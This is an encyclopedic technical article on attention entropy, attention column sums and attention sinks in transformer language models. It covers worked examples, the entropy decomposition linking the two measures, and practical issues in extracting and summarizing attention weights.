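# Attention entropy and attention column sums in transformer models

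## What do attention entropy and column sums measure?

Attention entropy and attention column sums are computed from the attention weights inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. When the model processes a piece of text, each weight gives the share of attention that goes to one other piece. Attention entropy measures how widely a piece of text spreads its attention over the rest, and a column sum measures the total attention a piece receives from all the others. Researchers use both to study how information moves through a model, and some use them to flag answers that are likely to be false. Both require the attention weights, which companies with closed models do not publish, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

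### From text to an attention matrix

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors as input and adds its output to them, so the vector at each position is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

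Most layers have an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The attention step has several heads that run in parallel, each adding its result to the stream independently. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design with eight heads per layer. GPT-2 small, which comes up again below, has 12 layers of 12 heads.

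Within a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token $i$ should attend to token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. (Without the division, long vectors would tend to produce very large scores.) Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the whole computation in one line:

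$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV$$

For each row, the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so each row of $A$ consists of non-negative weights that sum to one. The term $M$ is the causal mask, in the notation of *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024). It equals zero where $j \le i$ and minus infinity where $j > i$. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A model that writes one token at a time needs this restriction because the later tokens do not exist yet.

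The result, $A$, is the lower triangular attention matrix, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ attends to token $j$. The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. Row entropies and column sums depend only on $A$, so they describe only which tokens the information comes from. For example, a token can receive a lot of attention but add almost nothing to the output if its value vector is very short.

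### Row entropy

Row entropy is Shannon's entropy applied to one row of the matrix:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{i} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

The entropy $H_i$ measures how widely token $i$ spreads its attention. It is zero when all the weight falls on a single token and reaches its maximum, $\log i$, when the weight is spread evenly over all $i$ visible tokens. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base 2. Exponentiating the entropy gives a more tangible number, the count of tokens over which an even spread would have the same entropy.

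The maximum entropy grows with position, so token 500 can have a much higher entropy than token 5 just because more text precedes it. Dividing the entropy at position $i$ by $\log i$ removes this growth and puts every row between zero and one. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this normalized entropy by default for this reason. It is undefined for the first token because $\log 1 = 0$.

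Attention entropy measures how widely a token's attention is spread over the context. Li and colleagues counted how many positions a token needs to accumulate a fixed share of its attention. Low-entropy tokens needed fewer, but those positions could be nearby or far back in the text. Attention entropy also differs from the model's uncertainty about the next word, which is an entropy over the vocabulary rather than the context. Across 97,995 tokens of generated reasoning, the correlation between the two was −0.19. Whether or not the model is nearly certain of the next word, it can draw on a handful of earlier tokens or on hundreds.

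### Column sums

The column sum reads the same matrix in the other direction:

$$c_j = \sum_{i=j}^{n} A_{ij}$$

A token's column sum measures how much attention it receives in total. Each row of the attention matrix sums to one, so the column sums for a text of $n$ tokens add up to $n$ and average one. In a 100-token text, a token with a column sum of 40 receives 40% of all the attention in that head.

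The column sum has gone by several names, mostly in work on making models more efficient. *PoWER-BERT* (2020) used it as a "significance score" to decide which word vectors to drop partway through the network. *H2O* (2023) used a token's accumulated attention to decide whether to keep its key and value in the cache, which stores them so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. In that work, accumulated attention followed a power law, with a few tokens receiving far more than the rest. *Compactor* (2025) writes the same sum as $\mathbf{1}^\top A$, a row of ones multiplied by the attention matrix.

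### A worked example

For example, in a text of four tokens, one head's scaled scores for the fourth token might be 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which total 8, so the softmax gives weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The other rows are computed the same way, except that the mask sets the weights for later tokens to zero. Entropies below are in bits.

| Attending token | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Row entropy | Divided by log *i* |
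|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| **Column sum** | 2.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | | |

With base-2 logarithms, a weight of 1/2 contributes $\tfrac12 \times 1$ bit to the entropy, a weight of 1/4 contributes $\tfrac14 \times 2$, and a weight of 1/8 contributes $\tfrac18 \times 3$:

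$$H_1 = 0, \quad H_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1, \quad H_3 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1.5, \quad H_4 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac38 + \tfrac38 = 1.75$$

The column sums are

$$c_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 2.5, \quad c_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1, \quad c_3 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 = 0.375, \quad c_4 = \tfrac18 = 0.125$$

and $2.5 + 1 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 4$, as it must.

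Raw entropy rises from the second token to the fourth while normalised entropy falls, so the two measures rank these three tokens in opposite orders. The fourth token spreads its attention over more tokens than the second does, but less evenly across the tokens it can attend to. A finding about "high-entropy tokens" can therefore depend on which measure a study used.

The first token receives 2.5 of the 4 units of attention, partly because the mask lets four rows contribute to the first column and only one to the last. If every token spread its attention evenly, the first column would still sum to $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 \approx 2.08$. *AhaKV* (2025) and *Learning how to Forget* (2026) both correct for this advantage of early tokens when scoring cache entries.

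### Attention sinks and hallucinations

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many queries regardless of its meaning. It appears as a bright vertical stripe on a heat map of the attention matrix. In most language models the sink is the first token, often the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker with no content of its own. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that both receives heavy attention and carries little information. A large column sum is therefore not enough to identify a sink, because an informative token, such as a name that the rest of a passage keeps referring back to, can also have one.

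A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or that the supplied text does not support. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) call the first kind a factuality hallucination, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. They count the second as a faithfulness hallucination, and their example is a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa when the original passage places it in the Great Lakes region.

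Researchers disagree about whether every false answer is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the Paris games, which Summer Olympics was the latest, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and is asked where the document says they took place, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the games were in fact held there. Both usages remain current. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the split between factuality and faithfulness, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the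 narrower sense.

How hallucinations are defined and labeled determines what a detector learns to detect. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) defines hallucinations broadly, as outputs that are factually incorrect or lack support in the input. Its labels, however, come from a language model that compares each answer with a reference answer, with some manual review. The labels therefore record disagreement with the reference, whatever the reason.

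### How the field came to these measures, 2019–2023

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured the average entropy of each of BERT's 144 attention heads on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens. BERT is a transformer trained largely to fill in missing words. It has no causal mask, so its tokens attend in both directions. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention very broadly, typically giving no single word more than 10% of it. The output of such a head is roughly an average over the whole sentence. In the last layer, attention from the special token that opens every BERT input had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens.

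The same attention maps contained columns with large sums. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. This token occurs twice in most segments, and an even spread would have given it about 1/64 of the attention. Clark and colleagues doubted that separators gather a summary of the segment for other heads to use, because separators directed more than 90% of their attention at themselves and each other. They then measured how much small changes in each attention weight affect the model's training loss. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to separators had very little effect. They tentatively interpreted this attention as a "no-op", a default for words to which the head's function does not apply. For example, in one head, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the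 separator.

GPT-2, which has a causal mask and writes from left to right, puts much of its attention on the first token. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) showed many heads with all of their attention there, and suggested that models might benefit from a dedicated "null" position to receive it. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured the pattern in GPT-2 small using 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads more than 97% did. The sentences averaged about 28 tokens. At that length, perfectly even attention under a causal mask would give the first token about 14%, so the mask accounts for only a small part of the effect. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found a similar figure, 52%, for the larger GPT-2 Medium.

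Vig and Belinkov regarded this "null attention" as uninformative, so they dropped the first token's weight and rescaled the rest before computing entropy. Their entropies therefore describe only how the remaining attention spreads. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) noted that many BERT studies similarly excluded special tokens, and objected that conclusions from the remaining attention are unsafe if the special tokens matter when the model runs.

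The first tokens of a text matter in at least some models. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted language models to handle endless conversations with a fixed amount of memory. The obvious method is to keep only the most recent keys and values in the cache. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book of 65,000 tokens rose to 5,158. Perplexity measures prediction error and is roughly the number of equally likely next words. Keeping the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their content. They named such tokens attention sinks.

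The worked example shows how discarding one token can do this much damage. In the fourth row, the exponentials were 4, 2, 1 and 1. Deleting the first token reduces their total from 8 to 4, so every remaining weight doubles, including the weights on tokens the head had almost ignored. This is also consistent with the tiny responses Clark and colleagues measured in BERT, since slightly adjusting the weight on a separator is a much milder intervention than deleting a sink from the softmax. The damage varied considerably between models. With a cache of 2,048 tokens and no initial tokens, perplexity was 460 for MPT-7B but only 17.9 for Falcon-7B. Restoring the first four tokens lowered it to 15.0 and 12.1 respectively.

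Gu and colleagues later found sinks in models as small as Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tracked both attention entropy and column sums through the layers of the same models. They call the average row entropy of a head its mixing score. The sink score is the column sum divided by the number of tokens.

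## How does one quantity constrain the other?

The mixing score and the sink score come from the same matrix, so each limits the other. If nearly all the attention goes to one token, most rows must put nearly all their weight on it, so their entropies are low. Low entropies don't imply that attention is concentrated on one token, because each row could put all its weight on a different token. A standard identity from information theory gives the exact relation.

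### The entropy decomposition

Dividing each column sum by the number of tokens $n$ gives shares that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{c_j}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n} A_{ij}$$

The share $p_j$ is token $j$'s sink score. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call it the causal column mass and describe a sink as an imbalance between columns. Together, the shares form the average of all the rows. Each share $p_j$ is also the probability of drawing token $j$ if we pick an attending token uniformly at random, then pick one of the tokens it can see according to the weights in its row. The entropy of the shares, $H(p)$, measures how evenly the head spreads its attention over the tokens that receive it.

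The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far row $i$ is from this average:

$$D_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\log\frac{A_{ij}}{p_j} = -H_i - \sum_j A_{ij}\log p_j$$

It is zero when the row equals the average and positive otherwise. Averaging over all the rows turns the $A_{ij}$ in the last term into $p_j$, so that term becomes $H(p)$. Rearranging gives

$$H(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i$$

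The entropy of the column shares equals the mean row entropy plus the average divergence of the rows from their mean. This average divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the rows. It is also the mutual information between query position and key position, which is how much knowing the attending token reduces uncertainty about the attended token.

In the four-token example from the previous section, the row entropies are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 bits, with an average of 1.06. The column shares are 0.625, 0.25, 0.094 and 0.031, with an entropy of 1.40 bits. The four rows diverge from those shares by 0.68, 0.34, 0.19 and 0.14 bits. The average divergence is 0.34 bits, which matches the difference between the column entropy and the average row entropy. Half of the total divergence comes from the first row, where the mask lets the token attend only to itself.

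Several papers apply this identity or part of it to attention, mostly in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens and have no causal mask. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a normalized form of the mutual information to compare two ways of training on unlabelled images. Contrastive learning trains a model to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly, while masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches. In the later layers, the contrastive model had much lower mutual information, because its patches all attended to nearly the same object outline wherever they were in the image.

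*Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) writes the same quantity as the average divergence of the rows from their mean. It is zero when the attention matrix has vertical stripes and high when it has diagonals. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) writes it as the difference between the two entropies and notes that it is zero whenever all queries share the same distribution, "whether that distribution is diffuse or concentrated".

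Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so if all rows of the attention matrix are identical, every row must put its full weight on the first token. A perfect first-token sink is therefore the only causal head whose attention does not depend on which token is attending.

Since divergences are never negative, the mean row entropy can't exceed $H(p)$. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer for tabular data, warns that, as a result, averaging attention matrices over examples before computing the entropy, instead of averaging the entropies, gives values that are too high.

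### Four heads on four tokens

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues turn $H(p)$ into a measure of how unevenly tokens receive attention, which they call ColSum Concentration:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log n}$$

Column concentration $C$ is one when a single token receives all the attention and zero when all column sums are equal. The mixing score is at most $(1 - C)\log n$, so a highly concentrated head must have a low mixing score.

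The table compares four idealized causal heads on four tokens, with entropies in nats. In the sink head, every token attends to the first. In the identity head, every token attends to itself. In the previous-token head, every token attends to the one before it, except the first, which attends to itself. In the uniform head, each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens.

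| Head | Column sums | Mean row entropy | Average divergence | Entropy of column shares | Column concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sink | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Identity | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Previous-token | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 2.08, 1.08, 0.58, 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 0.17 |

(The entropies in the last row add up before rounding.)

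The sink, identity and previous-token heads all have a mean row entropy of zero, but their column concentrations are 1, 0 and 0.25. When the row entropy is zero, $H(p)$ consists entirely of divergence and can lie anywhere between zero and $\log n$. A low mixing score is therefore compatible with any column concentration, while a high one rules out a dominant column.

The ambiguity causes problems in practice. *Page-EntroKV* (2026) describes a method for choosing which keys and values to keep in the cache. It pools scores from several heads and gives more weight to low-entropy heads, on the reasoning that they are retrieving something specific. A sink head also has low entropy, so it would get the same large weight and skew the pooled scores towards the sink. The method therefore removes the sink tokens before it computes the entropy (collision entropy, a variant of Shannon's). A pure sink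 head's remaining attention is spread evenly, so its entropy is maximal and its weight goes to zero as the text gets longer. A head that retrieves one relevant token still has low entropy and keeps its weight.

### What the causal mask does to column sums

In the uniform head, the query and key vectors express no preference between tokens, and yet the first column sums to 2.08 and the last to 0.25. The mask alone produces this difference. Token $i$ sees $i$ tokens and gives each of them $1/i$ of its attention, so column $j$ collects

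$$c_j = \sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i} \approx \log\frac{n}{j}$$

*Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) gives this approximation. In a 100-token text, the first column sums to 5.19, the fiftieth to 0.71 and the last to 0.01. Only the first 37 tokens receive more attention than the average of one.

The exact sums depend on the mask. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) derives them for a mask that also stops every token after the first from attending to itself. With four tokens, the first column then sums to 2.83 and the last to zero.

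Attention is also roughly uniform before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) notes that the expected dot product between a query and a key is about zero at that point, so the softmax spreads attention evenly over the visible tokens. An untrained model's column sums are therefore already larger for earlier tokens.

The mask accounted for only a small part of the sink in GPT-2 small, and its contribution shrinks as texts get longer. Under uniform attention, the first token's share of total attention is 52% for 4 tokens, 5.2% for 100 and about 0.75% for 1,000. The share falls because the first token's column sum grows only logarithmically with length, while total attention grows linearly.

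Under a causal mask, stacking layers increases the first token's influence on later tokens. In a model with uniform attention and no residual connections, the last of four tokens takes 25% of its content from the first token after one layer. This rises to 52% after two layers, because the other tokens it reads from already contain some of the first token's content, and to 72% after three. Residual connections slow this down by carrying each token's own vector forward. If they supply half of each layer's output, the figure after two layers is 26%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added. These results describe influence through the whole stack and don't by themselves imply larger column sums in any single head.

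*LOTFormer* (2025) proves that a causal head can have equal column sums only if it moves no information between tokens. Only the last token can attend to the last token, so for the last column to sum to one, that token must give itself all its attention. Only the next-to-last token can then contribute to the next-to-last column, so it must also attend only to itself. The argument repeats up to the first row, which leaves the identity matrix. Because *LOTFormer*'s method forces both rows and columns to sum to one, the paper restricts it to attention without a causal mask. Every causal head except the identity therefore has a column concentration above zero, including a uniform head, which scores 0.17 for 4 tokens and about 0.09 for 100.

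Column sums reflect more than position. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, computed the average attention each token receives in 67 open-weight models, weighted by the size of the vector the head writes from that token. They combined all the heads of a model into one profile per document and removed the average effect of position. One model's profile had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, but only 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. Unweighted attention gave similar agreement, and leaving out punctuation and spaces raised the correlation slightly. These results suggest that, apart from position, which tokens attract attention across a whole model depends largely on the text.

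### What a given sink score implies

The sink score of the BOS token sets a minimum for column concentration. Suppose BOS has a score of $s$. The entropy of the column shares is highest, and the concentration lowest, when the remaining $1 - s$ is spread evenly over the other $n - 1$ tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues obtain

$$C_{\min}(s) = 1 + \frac{s\log s + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{n-1}}{\log n}$$

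For 100 tokens and a score of 0.5, the numerator is $-0.35 - 2.64 = -2.99$. Dividing by $\log 100 = 4.61$ gives $-0.65$, so the concentration is at least 0.35. For a score of 0.9, the numerator is $-0.78$ and the concentration is at least 0.83. The absolute value of the numerator is the largest possible value of $H(p)$, so the mean row entropy cannot exceed it.

| BOS sink score | Minimum concentration, 100 tokens | Minimum concentration, 1,000 tokens | Ceiling on mean row entropy, 100 tokens (nats) |
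|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 2.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The ceiling only matters for strong sinks. On 100 tokens, a uniform causal head has the maximum mean row entropy of 3.64 nats, so a ceiling of 3.83 has no effect. A score of 0.5 still allows quite broad attention. A head that gives half of each token's attention to BOS and spreads the rest evenly has a mean row entropy of about 2.5 nats, equivalent to an even spread over 12 tokens. At a score of 0.9, the ceiling is 0.78 nats, equivalent to an even spread over just over two tokens.

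The minimum can be reached under a causal mask. This happens when every token after the first splits its attention between itself and BOS in the same proportion, because the diagonal then adds the same amount to every column except the BOS column.

The bound also shows that the same threshold is not equivalent on the two scales. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure the sink rate by counting heads with a BOS sink score of at least 0.3, and they separately count heads with a column concentration above 0.3. On a 100-token text, a sink score of 0.3 guarantees only that the concentration is at least 0.17. Guaranteeing a concentration of 0.3 requires a sink score of about 0.45.

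An analogous identity holds for each row. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, split a row into the weight $s$ on the sink and the distribution $\pi$ of the remaining attention over the other tokens:

$$H = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi)$$

Here $H_b(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$ is the entropy of the two-way split between the sink and everything else. When $s = 0.9$, the entropy over the other tokens contributes only a tenth of its value to the row's entropy. As $s$ grows beyond one half, the row's entropy falls even if $\pi$ doesn't change.

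A fall in attention entropy during training can therefore come from a growing sink or from sharper attention among the other tokens. Papamichalis and Ruane separated these two causes in five Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, entropy fell by 1.6 nats while $H(\pi)$ changed by only 0.07. The share of the drop not explained by a fall in $H(\pi)$ was 30% at 70 million parameters, 53% at 160 million, 70% at 410 million, 95% at 1 billion and 79% at 1.4 billion.

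This analysis was exploratory. Before running the models, Papamichalis and Ruane predicted that another measure of spread among the non-sink tokens would stay roughly flat while entropy fell. That measure changed by 57% to 85% in the three smallest models, and only the 1-billion-parameter model came close to the prediction. The growing sink looks like the main cause of the fall in entropy in the larger models, but attention to the other tokens also changed.

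### Telling sinks, identity heads and uniform heads apart

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that neither the mixing score nor column concentration alone separates sink, identity and uniform heads. Column concentration identifies sinks but barely distinguishes identity heads, where it is zero, from uniform heads, where it is very low. Row entropy identifies uniform heads but is equally low for sink, identity and previous-token heads.

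They considered merging the two into one number:

$$\mathrm{Mix2D}(\alpha) = \alpha\, C + (1-\alpha)\, H_{\text{row}}$$

The score was meant to be near 1 for sinks, near 0.5 for identity heads and near 0 for uniform heads, given a suitable $\alpha$. The printed formula can't produce these values, because an identity head has zero concentration and zero row entropy and so scores 0. Replacing $H_{\text{row}}$ with $1 - H_{\text{row}}$, with entropy scaled between 0 and 1, gives the intended order. The paper reports that the score was not very informative in practice and omits it from the analysis, without giving details.

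Very different heads can get the same score, which is likely a problem. With 100 tokens, $\alpha = 0.5$, the corrected formula, and mean row entropy divided by $\log 100$, an identity head scores 0.5. So does a head that sends 58% of each later token's attention to BOS and spreads the rest evenly, with concentration and scaled row entropy both at 0.47. The identity head gives each token only its own information, while the other head combines a fairly strong sink with broad mixing.

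For the sharp patterns, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use a sink-versus-identity index instead:

$$\mathrm{SVI} = \frac{B}{B + D}$$

$B$ is the average attention to BOS. $D$ is the average attention from each token to itself, which is the mean of the matrix diagonal. The index is 1 for a pure BOS sink, 0 for a pure identity head, and in between for heads that mix the two patterns. The values here exclude the first row because the first token's attention to itself is both in the BOS column and on the diagonal.

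The index is not very informative when $B + D$ is small. In a 100-token text, only the second position in a previous-token head attends to BOS, so the head's $B$ is about 0.01. Its $D$ is zero, so its index is 1, the same as a perfect sink's. A uniform head has equal $B$ and $D$ and an index of 0.5, although only about 8% of its attention goes to BOS or the diagonal. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues therefore plot each head with the index on one axis and $B + D$ on the other. Previous-token and uniform heads both appear low on the plot, and the mixing score can distinguish them.

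The mixing score and column concentration can't replace this index, even together. The previous-token head has a concentration of 0.25 on four tokens but only 0.003 on 100 tokens, which is practically the same as an identity head. Both heads also have zero row entropy. The diagonal term $D$ separates them, since it is 1 for the identity head and 0 for the previous-token head.

Column concentration remains useful because it can be measured without knowing in advance which token is the sink. A head whose attention collects on a token other than BOS has a low BOS score but a high concentration. In Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found one such head, which a search based on BOS attention alone would have missed.

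## How are the two quantities measured, and what distorts them?

To measure either quantity, researchers first extract the attention matrix from the model, which requires running the model in a slower setting and uses a lot of memory. They then choose among several ways of summarizing the matrix, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head.

### Getting the weights out of the model

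Researchers usually run a text through the model, save the attention weights, compute row entropies and column sums for each head, and average the results over tokens, heads and layers. If the text already exists, as a finished answer does, a single pass gives every row. The model need not have written the text. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, ran answers from GPT-4 and other models through Llama-3-8B, since outsiders can't access GPT-4's weights. Their measurements describe how Llama attends to the text, which may differ from how GPT-4 attended while writing it.

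Fast GPU programs such as FlashAttention process the attention matrix in blocks and never store it. To save the attention weights, researchers switch to the slower "eager" method, which builds each matrix in full. In the Transformers library, the `attn_implementation` argument selects the method, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*.

Attention weights extracted from a causal model need checking for zeros above the diagonal, because row sums alone can miss an error. In the forum question *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*, a user printed one head's weights for "Cats chase dogs" and got a first row of 0.35, 0.20, 0.04, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.26. The row sums to one, as it should, but the first token appears to attend to five later ones.

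The memory needed for attention matrices grows with the square of the text's length. For a layer with 32 heads and two bytes per attention weight, a text of 4,096 tokens takes $32 \times 4096^2 \times 2$ bytes, or about 1 GB. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, calculate that keeping the attention weights from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would take 152 GiB at 8,400 tokens, more than their GPU holds. Processing one layer at a time and discarding its attention weights avoids most of this memory use.

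### What a streaming computation can avoid

Row entropy doesn't require a stored matrix at all. Let $s_{ij}$ be the scaled score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and let $Z_i = \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}$ be the total by which the softmax divides row $i$. Since $\log A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log Z_i$,

$$H_i = \log Z_i - \sum_j A_{ij}\, s_{ij}$$

FlashAttention already computes $Z_i$ as a running total over the keys. A second running total, of $e^{s_{ij}} s_{ij}$, is enough to give the entropy at the end of the row. For the fourth token in the first worked example, $Z$ is 8 and the weighted average score is 0.87, so the entropy is $\ln 8 - 0.87 = 1.21$ nats, or 1.75 bits, as before.

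Column sums take more work than row statistics because each entry in a column has a different $Z_i$, which is available only after that row is finished. Volodichev and colleagues therefore go through all the scores a second time, using the stored totals, and *Learning how to Forget* gives the same formula. On long texts, row statistics added 1–30% to the time for one attention layer, and including column sums raised this to 16–87%. The BOS column alone doesn't require a second pass, since it takes only one extra score per row.

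Computing the statistics behind five published detectors across all of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. The program computes them only for the response's rows, so its column sums leave out attention from the prompt and are not comparable with sums over the whole text.

Streaming is also more accurate. The eager method in this comparison rounded each weight to a 16-bit format before summing, which gave an average entropy error of up to 0.016 nats, compared with 0.0000035 for the streaming version. The rounding hardly changed how heads ranked, with rank correlations of at least 0.998, so it matters mainly for exact values.

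### Shannon and Rényi entropy

Some studies replace Shannon's entropy with the Rényi entropy of order 2, the collision entropy mentioned earlier:

$$H_i^{(2)} = -\log \sum_j A_{ij}^2$$

Squaring makes small weights count for very little. Suppose one row puts half its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others, while a second row spreads its attention evenly over five tokens. Exponentiating the Shannon entropy gives an effective count of 20 tokens for the first row and 5 for the second. Exponentiating the Rényi entropy gives about 4 and 5, so the first row is much broader than the second by Shannon entropy but slightly narrower by Rényi entropy.

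Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, chose the Rényi version because it measures how easily a row's weights change. The softmax's Jacobian, the matrix of its responses to small changes in the scores, has diagonal entries $A_{ij} - A_{ij}^2$. Adding these up gives its trace:

$$\mathrm{tr}(J_i) = 1 - \sum_j A_{ij}^2 = 1 - e^{-H_i^{(2)}}$$

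The trace is zero when one token gets all the weight, because small changes in the scores then barely change the weights. The feature they call head entropy is this trace, averaged over tokens. The trace rises from 0 for one token to 0.9 for an even spread over 10 and 0.99 for an even spread over 100, so its average mostly reflects differences among sharply focused rows. An average of entropies counts the step from 10 tokens to 100 as much as the step from 1 to 10.

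The result also depends on which rows are averaged. Ostmeier and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark that supplies source passages with each question. The questions averaged 1,242 tokens and the model's final answers only 8. An average over every token would mostly describe how the model read the passages, so the researchers average over the question, the reasoning and the answer separately.

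### Sink scores and sink rates

Studies also differ in how they turn column sums into sink scores. Kim and colleagues divide each sum by all $n$ queries, which gives the sink score defined earlier. Gu and colleagues divide by only the $n - j + 1$ queries that can attend to token $j$. The two scores agree for the first token, which every query can attend to, but differ for later ones. Binkowski and colleagues also average over only those queries, but they give the divisor as $T - i$, where $T$ is the length of the text and $i$ is the token's position. Since they count positions from one, this divisor would be zero for the last token. It is correct if positions start at zero, as they do in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025).

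Some studies leave out early queries, which can attend to only a few tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) skips the first query because it can attend only to itself. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) skips the first 16 queries.

The following head on four tokens shows how much these choices can matter.

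| Attending token | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The measures give these scores:

| Measure | Formula | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | $c_j = \sum_{i \ge j} A_{ij}$ | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Mean over all queries | $c_j / n$ | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
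| Mean over eligible queries | $c_j / (n-j+1)$ | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| First token, skipping the first query | $(c_1 - 1)/(n-1)$ | 0.27 | – | – | – |
| Position-corrected mean | $\frac{1}{n-j+1}\sum_{i \ge j} i\,A_{ij}$ | 0.73 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.80 |

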